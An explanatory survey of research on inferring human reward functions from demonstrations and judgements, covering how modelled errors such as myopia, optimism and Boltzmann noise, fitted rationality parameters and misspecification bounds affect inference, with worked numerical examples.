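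Mistakes are useful partly because they can put an upper limit on how much a demonstrator values something. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) adds less skilled demonstrators to a perfect one and assumes that the observer knows a limit on how much reward each of them loses. If a less skilled demonstrator doesn't press the tea button, and the observer knows that this loses them at most 1.5, the tea can't be worth more than 1.5. The perfect demonstrator's behavior doesn't set this upper limit. The less skilled demonstrator adds no information if they behave like the perfect one, or if the known limit is too loose.

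Even a harmless habit can help an observer infer an agent's goal. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an agent that always took one particular route to each of two goals, although other routes were just as short. Its first moves towards one goal were equally good for reaching the other, so an observer couldn't tell where it was going just by assuming it was efficient, but could after learning its habits.

### A grid and a merging car

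Random MDPs have no structure that a person would recognise, so Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 5 × 5 icy grid from the earlier optimism example. Two squares each paid a reward from 0 to 4, which gave 25 candidate pairs of rewards. The results were similar, and the reasons for them are easier to see on the grid.

Suppose the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller one is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner detours around the hole to the larger reward either way. A demonstrator with a horizon of 5 steps heads for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so the observer can tell which value it has. Boltzmann noise reveals the overall size of the rewards. A perfect planner behaves identically whether both rewards are worth 1 or both are worth 4, but a noisy demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when the rewards are larger.

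The researchers also simulated a driver who wants to merge between two slower cars without losing speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The observer knows this planning horizon but not how much the driver cares about speed. The weight on speed has four possible values, so the prior alone gives a log loss of 1.386.

| Horizon | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Driving score with the estimated weights |
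|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver with a horizon of 7 merges between the cars however much they care about speed, so the observer learns almost nothing about their preferences. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cares enough about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front.

The log losses at 3 and 5 steps nearly match those in the walker's table for a split into two pairs (0.693) and a split of one against three (0.824). This suggests that the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals little more than whether the weight on speed is above some threshold.

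The last two columns of the driving table come from a different algorithm, which searches for a single best estimate of the weights. A value of 1 is perfect in both columns. These results are weaker evidence, because the researchers tested only one true weight on speed and started the search from the correct answer. The 5-step demonstrator led to the best driving but not the most accurate weights.

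Each step in this simulation lasted a tenth of a second, so even the longest horizon covered only 0.7 seconds. The table compares only three very short-sighted drivers because the task was too complex for the researchers to calculate perfect driving. The results support the claim that a shorter horizon can reveal more about preferences, but they don't show how any of the three would compare with a driver who planned well.

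### When the observer assumes only noise

All these benefits require the observer to know about the error. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume that the same demonstrators were all Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10, inference became far worse in both the random MDPs and the driving task. Assuming the wrong model affected inference much more than which error the demonstrator made, and the observer could end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

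An observer can do worse than its prior because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. The walker with a γ of 0.5 always turns left, so its walks don't show whether the café is worth 7, 8, 10 or 12. An observer that knows this stays at the prior's log loss of 1.386. An observer that assumes a γ of 0.9 and Boltzmann noise with a β of 1 treats every left turn as evidence of a low value. Its log loss, averaged over the four candidate values, is 2.1 after one walk and 4.9 after three.

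The same thing happens on the icy grid. A demonstrator with a horizon of 4 steps or fewer goes to the nearer reward because the farther one lies beyond the horizon. An observer who assumes noisy but far-sighted planning concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the farther one.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found both effects in demonstrators who were still learning their task. In their simplest example, each of two buttons is equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. An experienced demonstrator has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. A beginner who likes apples tends to repeat whichever button has just produced one, and this pattern reveals the preference.

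On a grid with 25 candidate reward functions, learners also revealed more than experienced demonstrators when both were noisy, but less when both were precise. When the observer modelled learners as experienced demonstrators, or experienced demonstrators as learners, the probability it assigned to the true reward function barely rose above its initial 4%, even after 181 attempts at the task.

An observer with an approximate model of the demonstrator's error can avoid much of this damage. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases an observer who knew the type of error but assumed the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. An observer who mistook a low γ for a cut-off horizon, or vice versa, also did better.

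The earlier choice between a near reward and a far one helps explain this. Assuming a γ of 0.8 gave a much looser upper limit on the far reward than assuming 0.99. A low γ is the wrong explanation for a demonstrator with a cut-off horizon, but assuming it keeps the observer from inferring too much from the choice.

An observer may do better than the Boltzmann observer and still do badly. If an observer assumes a γ of 0.75 for the walker whose γ is really 0.5, again with a β of 1, the average log loss after three walks is 2.4, which is half the loss of the observer who assumed 0.9 but still higher than the prior's. The comparison with Boltzmann noise also depends on the fixed β of 10, since an observer who expected more noise would have drawn weaker conclusions and made less confident mistakes.

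### From simulated demonstrators to people

Chan and colleagues gave each simulated demonstrator a single error of known strength, but real people combine several errors, and researchers don't know their strengths in advance. The true reward function was also always among the 64, 25 or 4 candidates that the observer considered. With real people, the candidates may not include the true reward function, in which case a more precise inference only makes the observer more confident in a wrong one.

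An observer can avoid the worst mistakes with a rough model of a person's errors, but Chan and colleagues say that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one requires a precise model. They are hopeful because they think it is probably easier to learn how people err than to make them act rationally.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite Chan and colleagues' result as a reason to model human error accurately. But their own method is more cautious. It uses a language model to estimate which judgements are biased and gives those less weight in training, rather than trying to extract extra information from them.

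### Training people to demonstrate short-sightedly

If observers can't easily work out which error a person makes, they could try to choose the error themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate a task irrationally, for example by planning only a few steps ahead, so that the observer would know which error to expect. They leave testing this with real people to future work.

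The closest human evidence concerns judgements rather than demonstrations. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a rule for comparing pairs of short clips from a delivery game. One group learned to add up the points collected within each clip, a short-sighted rule because it ignores everything that happens afterwards. Another group learned to judge how far each clip fell short of the best possible play. Each group had only ten people, but both followed their rule significantly more closely than untrained people did.

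When the participants moved on to a different game, only the short-sighted rule carried over. The researchers suspect the other rule was so demanding that it tired people out. The short-sighted rule's carrying over is encouraging for the idea of teaching myopia, but the reward functions learned from that group's judgements in the original game performed comparatively poorly, so it wasn't enough for people to follow a rule that the algorithm knew.

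People can also adjust their demonstrations when they get help. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022), an interface guided participants towards another person's way of doing a task. Their demonstrations became much more compatible with that person's, and participants rated the mental demand only 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale. But copying a style is easier to check than planning fewer steps ahead, because an interface can't measure how far ahead someone is thinking. Deliberate short-sightedness can also be dangerous. The simulated driver revealed a strong preference for speed by leaving the road, so people would have to give such demonstrations in a simulator.

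Asking people to teach may be simpler than training them to make mistakes. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016), 60 people crossed a grid where tiles of three colours were either safe or lost them points. Half just did the task. The other half knew that someone would watch them and then use what they showed on a new grid. These teachers made detours over safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between safe tiles, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the rest. A standard IRL algorithm inferred the rewards better from the teachers, even though it modelled everyone as simply doing the task.

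Assuming that people are teaching is riskier for an observer than assuming that they are just doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reanalysed the data from this experiment under both assumptions. The least accurate inferences came from assuming that people were teaching when they weren't. Even with the real teachers, this assumption gave slightly less accurate inferences than the other, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

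One reason is that people responded differently to the same instructions. The model of teaching was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group, and the rest behaved more as if they were just doing the task. In simulations with this mixture, the observer who expected teaching became about ten percentage points less accurate, while the other observer's accuracy hardly changed. If training in short-sightedness also worked on only some people, an observer who assumed it had worked on everyone would misread the others.

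## Can the errors be treated as random noise of an adjustable amount?

An observer who doesn't know which error a person makes can treat every error as noise and adjust how much noise to expect. Chan and colleagues' observer instead fixed β at 10 for everyone. Many studies leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or choose a value by rule of thumb rather than estimating it.

### Measuring the noise with a known reward

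Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measure β before they infer anything. They tell a person which reward function to pursue, record the person's choices, and find the β that makes those choices most probable:

fitted β = the β that maximises Σ log P(choice | known reward, β)

They then use this β to infer reward functions they don't know.

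Suppose an observer asks the walker on square 2 to act as if the kiosk were worth 5 and the café 10, and the walker goes right on 65 of 100 walks. Going right is worth 3.1 more than going left, so the best-fitting β solves 1/(1 + exp(−3.1β)) = 0.65, which gives β ≈ 0.2.

The observer needs a known reward because the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the rewards. A β of 0.2 with a kiosk worth 5 and a café worth 10 predicts the same walks as a β of 1 with a kiosk worth 1 and a café worth 2. The observer can't tell from the walks alone whether a walker is careless or doesn't much mind where they end up.

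Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on 10 × 10 grids with tiles in four colours. Each reward function gave every colour a value, and the observer considered 1,000 such functions, all scaled to the same size. The simulated person responded five times to each of four known reward functions and then five times to an unknown one. The responses were demonstrations (routes through the grid), comparisons (choices between two routes) or stops (the point where the person would halt a robot on its route). The researchers scored the observer by regret, which is 0 if a robot pursuing the inferred reward does as well as one pursuing the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than one moving at random.

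When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average, and regret was about as low as with the true β. An observer who assumed a β of 1 did much worse when the people were very noisy.

The researchers also tried the method on seven people, who each worked with five reward functions. For each function, they fitted β to the person's responses on the other four. Fitting β lowered regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the observer could choose which kind of response to ask for (p = 0.0001), because β also affects which kind is most informative. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were precise, but less informative when they were noisy.

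Seven people is a small sample, and the task mostly produced one kind of error. Participants steered with arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if they didn't press a key in time. Such slips are close to random noise, so the study provides little evidence about whether fitting β can correct for short-sightedness or optimism in people.

### Why it is safer to expect too much noise

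How badly a wrong β misleads the observer depends heavily on whether it is too high or too low. Suppose the walker's true β is 0.2, and the observer knows that the kiosk is worth 5 but thinks the café is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. The café is really worth 10, and the walker again goes right 65 times and left 35 times.

| Assumed β | Observer's conclusion after 100 walks |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 to 1 in favour of 10 |
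| 0.2 (correct) | 2,600 to 1 in favour of 10 |
| 0.8 | 1,200 to 1 in favour of 2 |
| 1 | 100 million to 1 in favour of 2 |

An observer who assumes a quarter of the true β reaches the right answer slowly, but one who assumes four times the true β becomes confident of the wrong answer, and observing more walks would make this worse.

The reason is that a mistake seems less probable to an observer who assumes a higher β. If the café is worth 10, the probability of a left turn is 1 in 23 when β is 1, 1 in 490 when β is 2, and 1 in 5.4 million when β is 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that, after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the café is worth 2, a left turn is the right choice, so its probability rises with β. With a high β, a few mistakes can therefore outweigh many good choices in the observer's inference.

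A low β can do harm even when the person is perfect, although Ghosal and colleagues also argue that it does none because the true reward function always remains one of the best-fitting ones. In the earlier example of a button that dispenses tea, suppose the tea is worth 1 and the person presses the button every time. After 20 presses, an observer who assumes a β of 1 thinks a value of 4 is over 300 times as likely as a value of 1, and might then recommend a less reliable machine that isn't worth using. Similarly, when the observer in the simulations underestimated β, regret stayed low but the inferred reward values were less accurate.

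Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a different algorithm in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm estimates a probability distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it, which is much faster than solving the Bellman equation for every candidate reward function. They chose four values of β, ranging from nearly random to nearly perfect behaviour, and tested every combination of true and assumed β on simulated grids. They ran each test with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Slightly underestimating β was generally safer than overestimating it, and with very little data it worked better than using the true value. With a low β, each action counts as weaker evidence about the rewards, so the algorithm is less likely to overfit to a few actions. The demonstrators were all Boltzmann-rational, so the finding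 concerns random error. Bajgar and colleagues leave estimating β to future work.

How much a wrong β distorts the inference also depends on what else the observer knows. In the table, the observer can't explain the frequent left turns by shrinking all the rewards, because the kiosk's value is fixed at 5. An observer who assumed a β of 1 but knew neither value could conclude that the kiosk is worth 1 and the café 2, which gets their ratio right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this equivalence between rescaling the rewards and changing β to show that, if the rescaled reward function is among the candidates, the demonstrator's apparent loss is at most proportional to the square of (true β/assumed β − 1).

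### Why it works better for myopia than for optimism

Ghosal and colleagues next gave their simulated people systematic errors, using the same formulas as Chan and colleagues. Some were myopic, with a low γ, and some were optimists or pessimists. Others had extremal bias, which means they cared about the best moment of an experience instead of the total. All of them had Boltzmann noise with a β of 1. The researchers compared an observer who assumed a β of 1, one who fitted β, and one who knew the exact error.

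With demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for myopia and extremal bias. In a test that combined the two errors, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the observer who knew the errors. But regret was often much higher with a fitted β than when the observer knew the error, and fitting β did not lower regret for optimism.

Part of the difference comes from how well β carries over from one reward function to another. When the best β was calculated for each error and every candidate reward function, the values were similar for myopic people but varied much more for optimists, so a β measured on known rewards could be wrong for the unknown one.

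For example, suppose a myopic person with a γ of 0.5 chooses between two routes of ten tiles each, one all red and one all blue. If blue is worth 0.5 more per tile, the blue route is worth 5 more in total. But the person halves the weight on each successive tile, so the difference seems to be only 1. If blue is worth 1 more per tile, the true difference is 10 and the apparent one is 2. In both cases myopia shrinks the difference to a fifth, which has the same effect as reducing β from 1 to 0.2.

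The earlier optimist with an ω of 0.5 thinks a fair toss for plus or minus 3 is worth 2.7, when it is worth 0. Given the choice between the toss and a sure gain of 1, the optimist usually wrongly chooses the toss. But the toss is better than a sure loss of 1, and in that case optimism makes the right choice even more likely.

| Person and choice | True advantage of the better option | Apparent advantage | Takes the better option | Best β |
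|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, blue worth 0.5 more per tile | 5 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.2 |
| Myopic, blue worth 1 more per tile | 10 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.2 |
| Optimist, toss or gain 1 | 1 | −1.7 | 15% | 0 |
| Optimist, toss or lose 1 | 1 | 3.7 | 98% | 3.7 |

An observer who fitted one β to equal numbers of the optimist's two choices would get 0.26. This β predicts that the optimist takes the better option 56% of the time in both cases, which is wrong for both.

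Fitting β helps with myopia only when myopia makes the person less decisive without changing which option they prefer. The walker with a γ of 0.5 prefers the kiosk, although the café is better when judged with a γ of 0.9. The best β for that choice is 0, as it is for the optimist who turns down a sure gain. The good result for myopia may therefore depend on the coloured grids, where rewards are spread over every tile. A choice between a small reward nearby and a large one far away would be a harder test.

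Even when the best β is stable, fitting it can work less well than knowing the demonstrator's error. With a γ of 0.1, the best β hardly varied between reward functions, and a Boltzmann model could closely match the myopic behaviour. But nearly all the candidate reward functions matched that behaviour about equally well, so the observer who fitted β did worse than the one who knew the error. With extreme optimism (an ω of 40) or equally extreme pessimism, none of the candidates matched the behaviour well.

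Some of the benefit of fitting β comes from expecting more noise. When the researchers lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5, the observer's results for myopic demonstrations came closer to those with the fitted β, and when they raised it to 5, the results got worse. An observer who can't calibrate β could get some of the benefit by choosing a low default.

How much fitting β helps also depends on the kind of response. It substantially improved inference from myopic comparisons, though over a narrower range of γ. It barely helped with stops. Optimism distorts demonstrations, but it shouldn't affect a comparison between two finished routes, just as it shouldn't affect ratings given in hindsight. An observer who suspects optimism may do better to ask for such comparisons than to adjust β.

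### Noise cannot reverse a preference

In the Boltzmann model, any β above 0 makes the better option more likely. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the formula from axioms that include this property as a minimal condition of rationality. The paper proposes the axioms as rules for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people, who often break them.

Many people prefer a certain $100 to an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, point out that if the reward is the amount of money, a noise model can at best match this behaviour by treating both choices as equally likely. They asked 30 people whether they would stop or accelerate at a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, while stopping meant a fine for returning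 the car late. Even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, which made accelerating the better choice on average, more people chose to stop than to accelerate.

A negative β would reverse the prediction, but also every other prediction. It would fit the optimist who tosses the coin instead of taking a sure gain, but not the same optimist who tosses the coin to avoid a sure loss.

Consistent mistakes also occur in longer tasks. Laidlaw and Dragan tested a Boltzmann model on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Although the model was given the game's reward, it predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Players repeated the same inefficient actions, and the model kept predicting better ones. They argue that if the model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't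 be used to infer the right reward from that behaviour.

Their solution keeps the noise but applies it to the whole policy instead of to each action. The model assumes that a person picks one policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected total reward, and then sticks to it. This model predicted the players nearly as well as one trained on separate records of human play.

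The researchers haven't tested it for reward inference, but it could help with the short-sighted walker who goes left every morning. If the observer assumes that the walker chose a habit once and kept to it, a hundred left turns count as only one choice, and the probability that the café is worth 10 stays at the 6% it reached after the first morning. The observer is still wrong, but doesn't become more certain with each repetition.

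Another way to limit the damage is to estimate β and the reward together and treat a low β as a warning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this with a robot arm. In one example, a person pushes the arm down so that it carries cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate reward functions includes distance from the table. No candidate explains the push well, so the estimated β falls and the robot learns less from the push.

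This works only if the wrong reward functions fit badly. A café worth 2 perfectly explains a walker who always goes left, so estimating β and the café's value together would give a high β and the wrong value. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may similarly explain a person's behaviour fairly well with the wrong reward function and mistake the remaining difference for slight noise. Calibration on a known reward avoids this problem. An observer who knows that the café is worth 10 sees the walker always go left, estimates β as 0, and learns not to draw conclusions from these choices.

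### A different β for each judgement

If a single β is wrong for some choices, the observer can use several. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β. When the robot asks for extra demonstrations that focus on features the person neglected, it assumes a high β for those features and a low one for the rest.

Horter and colleagues go further and give every human judgement its own β when they train language models. Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem they address. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that a systematic influence on raters' preferences can distort the reward model even if their judgements are independent.

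In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's chosen answer. The β for that judgement is:

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a D of 0.3 gives a β of 0.95, while a D of 0.5 gives 0.05. The reward model therefore learns much more from a judgement with a D of 0.3 than from one with a D of 0.5.

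They tested the method on two collections of questions designed to provoke biased answers. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, including overconfidence, anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, and the larger has about 29,000 cases on 29 biases. They built the preferences artificially, without human raters, and usually included three judgements in favour of the biased answer for every one in favour of the correct answer.

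The table shows how often the trained language models chose the correct answer in the larger collection. The same model without this training was correct 42.4% of the time.

| Biased judgements per correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased judgements for every correct one, fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did just as badly as 1, and so did random values. No fixed β could help, because under the Boltzmann formula the reward model has to score the biased answer higher by (ln 3)/β to match a three-to-one majority. This gap is 1.1 when β is 1 and 11 when β is 0.1, so changing β changes the size of the gap, but the biased answer still scores higher.

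Giving each judgement its own β can change which answer the judgements favour overall, because a low β reduces the influence of a biased majority. If three biased judgements each have a β of 0.05 and the correct one has a β of 0.95, the correct one has more influence than the other three combined. To set β, the judge has to assess the chosen answer and not just the question. Accuracy on the smaller collection was 54.6% when β was based on the chosen answer, but 9.4% when it was based only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, which is about the same as with a fixed β.

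The method therefore depends on a judge that can recognise the bias. Compared with a fixed β, it raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training directly on the judge's verdicts, so it isn't clear how much the artificial human preferences contributed. They also acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which human preferences count.

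The method also needed some judgements to favour the correct answer. In these tests at least one in six did, and the method worked by giving that minority more weight. If every rater had preferred the biased answer, a low β would have stopped their judgements from influencing the reward model, but no positive β would have turned those judgements into evidence for the correct answer.

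## How accurate must the model of the demonstrator be?

No observer will have an exact model of how a person errs. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the type of error but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed the errors were only noise, so a roughly correct model seems worth having. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether an almost correct model of the demonstrator guarantees that the inferred reward function will be almost correct too.

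### Measuring the error in the model

Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's true policy and the one the observer assumes:

divergence = Σ over a of P_true(a | s) × ln( P_true(a | s) / P_assumed(a | s) )

The divergence, measured in nats, is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as the assumed policy gets worse at predicting the demonstrator's actions.

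Suppose the café is worth 10 and the walker on square 2 has a β of 1 and a γ of 0.85, but the observer assumes a γ of 0.9. The walker goes right 90.2% of the time, while the observer's model predicts 95.7% if the café is worth 10. The divergence between the actual and predicted choices is 0.027 nats. After enough walks, the observer accounts for the lower rate by estimating the café's value at 8.9 instead of 10.

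Here a small error in the model of the demonstrator produces a moderate error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model can cause an enormous error in the reward under some conditions but not under others.

### A demonstrator built to mislead

The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. The observer picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. For any assumed policy, any set of recorded actions and any divergence above 0, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator whose policy stays within that divergence of the assumed policy in every state. The observer's estimate can still differ from the demonstrator's true reward parameters by about half the width of the possible range.

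In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, sets the person's taste. Someone with a θ near 0 likes low numbers, and someone with a θ near 1 likes high ones. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees the person pick 1, and infers a θ of about 1. But if this person's θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval next to 1.

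If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number in it only about six times in ten thousand. The divergence is then about 0.01 nats, less than in the walker example, but the observer still concludes the opposite of the truth.

The construction works because Hong and colleagues choose the demonstrator after fixing the data, and place the quirk exactly where the recorded actions are. They require each recorded action to be the demonstrator's most probable one, but with continuous actions even the most probable one can be very rare. A record of two such actions would turn up about once in three million tries. They call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice, but it shows that no guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

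### When a better model means a better estimate

The optimistic theorem adds the assumption that both the true and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average is over the states the demonstrator visits, and is calculated only for the true reward function. Hong and colleagues also assume that an observer with the right model would recover the true parameters from the data, so the bound covers only the error caused by using the wrong model.

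Log-concavity means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, such as the café's value, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak, so once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla.

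The person with the strange quirk violates this condition. The log-probability of picking 1 is very high while θ is below 0.001, drops suddenly, and then climbs again as θ approaches 1.

The constant c depends on how much the behaviour reveals about the café's value. If the observer knows that the café is worth between 5 and 10, c is 0.027 for the choice on square 2, and the theorem limits the error to 1.4, which is close to the actual error of 1.1. If the range is 5 to 20 instead, c is about 3,000 times smaller, because at high values the walker almost always goes right, whatever the café's exact value. The theorem then limits the error to 77, which is useless because two values between 5 and 20 can't differ by more than 15.

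Ordinary behaviour can also break the assumption. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid where going up from the centre is best if an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could unknowingly draw a catastrophically wrong conclusion.

### What the bounds say about short-sightedness and false beliefs

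Hong and colleagues then work out how large the divergence can be when the demonstrator has the wrong discount factor. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R in size:

divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R × |γ_true − γ_assumed| / ((1 − γ_true) × (1 − γ_assumed))

A similar bound applies when the demonstrator has false beliefs about the outcomes of actions. The largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of the next states replaces the difference between the discount factors, and the denominator becomes (1 − γ)².

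Both bounds shrink to 0 as the model improves, but the bound for an error in γ can be too large to be informative. Suppose there are 5 actions and rewards of up to 1, and the observer assumes a γ of 0.99 when the true value is 0.9. The bound is then 2 × 5 × 0.09 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 900 nats, which excludes nothing, because no divergence in this setting can exceed about 200 nats. An observer who treated all five actions as equally likely would have a divergence of at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats. To bring the bound down to that level near γ = 0.99, the assumed and true discount factors would have to agree to within about 0.00002.

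The bound for false beliefs is just as loose. With a γ of 0.99, moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another gives a bound of 2,000 nats. These formulas show that the error disappears as the model approaches the truth. But they give no useful limit for modelling errors of a realistic size, so evidence about those has to come from experiments.

### Grids, a moon lander and ten people

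Hong and colleagues first simulated demonstrators on three small grids. A distant goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping point was worth 1, and patches of lava could trap the demonstrator. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others had too low a γ. The observer assumed that the demonstrator judged the risk accurately, was far-sighted, and acted with some noise. It then tried to infer the goal's value from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4.

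In all three grids, small divergences came with small errors in the goal's value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their thrusters or hadn't finished learning to fly.

The researchers also collected flights from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the pad. They trained a program to imitate the combined flights and used it as the true demonstrator. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed a near-perfect pilot with the imitation. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved as the imitation's share rose, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

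This is encouraging, but the test made improvement easier than it would be in practice. Each new model moved directly towards the demonstrator's actual policy. A researcher refining a theory of human error can't be sure of doing that, and may correct one mistake while introducing another. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, either the goal's value or the pad's position, which leaves few ways to explain behaviour wrongly.

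### Guarantees for every reward function

In their 2022 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for any reward function the demonstrator might have. They assume the observer has unlimited data and use two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

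The table shows which errors an observer can make and still meet each standard, if the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality.

| How the demonstrator differs from the observer's model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Different β | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Takes the best action most often in every state, but makes mistakes in a different pattern | guaranteed | not guaranteed |
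| Different γ | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| Different transition probabilities | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

A wrong β is harmless here as long as no reward's value is fixed in advance, because the observer can compensate by rescaling all the rewards, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

The second row allows mistakes that don't follow the exponential formula, but it excludes the short-sighted walker, who usually turns left when the café is the better choice. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal gets no guarantee under any of these errors.

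In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would at least lead to similar policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 (identical rankings of policies) to 1 (opposite rankings). For any error in γ or the transition probabilities, however small, there are reward functions for which the observer's answer can be at least 0.5 away from the truth, a distance they consider very large.

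A tiny error in the assumed discount factor, γ, can mislead an observer about what someone values. Suppose a loan pays 990 now and costs 1,000 one step later. To someone with a γ of 0.99, the payment and the cost cancel exactly. To someone with a γ of 0.98, the loan is worth 990 − 980 = 10, so they choose it over a gift worth 5. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.99 has to conclude that this person likes borrowing for its own sake. However small the error in γ, a large enough loan will mislead the observer in this way. If the true γ were 0.989, for example, a loan ten times as large would have the same effect.

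A bet does the same for errors in probability. A bet that wins 1,000 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails is worth nothing if the coin is fair, but worth 20 to someone who believes heads has a 51% chance. In an MDP, the loans and bets can be any large rewards that cancel out over time or across outcomes. Adding them to a reward function doesn't change the behaviour the observer's model predicts, but it can change what the demonstrator does.

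Even with the right γ and probabilities, a slight error in the observed policy can nearly reverse the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, such as Boltzmann rationality, two almost identical policies can come from reward functions with nearly opposite rankings. For example, someone who goes right 50.1% of the time slightly prefers right, while someone who goes right 49.9% of the time slightly prefers left.

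This result is less alarming if the person is almost indifferent, because they lose little when the observer gets their preference backwards. But a careless person with strong preferences could also choose almost evenly, and they would lose a lot from the same mistake. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts the reversal as a complete failure in both cases.

The observer can regain the guarantees if it knows more about the reward function in advance. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, there are no loans to misjudge, and the value of γ doesn't affect which policies are best. But the observer must be sure that the true reward function belongs to this restricted set.

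### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

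Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the shopper valuing the cheap bag at 2 more than the flashy one and at 2 less. With a β of 1, seeing the shopper buy the flashy bag raises the probability that they prefer it to 88%. If the robot's model included the fact that the shopper had noticed only the flashy bag, the probability would stay at 50%, since the shopper would have bought it either way. Similarly, a demonstrator with a horizon of 5 steps may take a nearby reward without considering a larger one 10 steps away.

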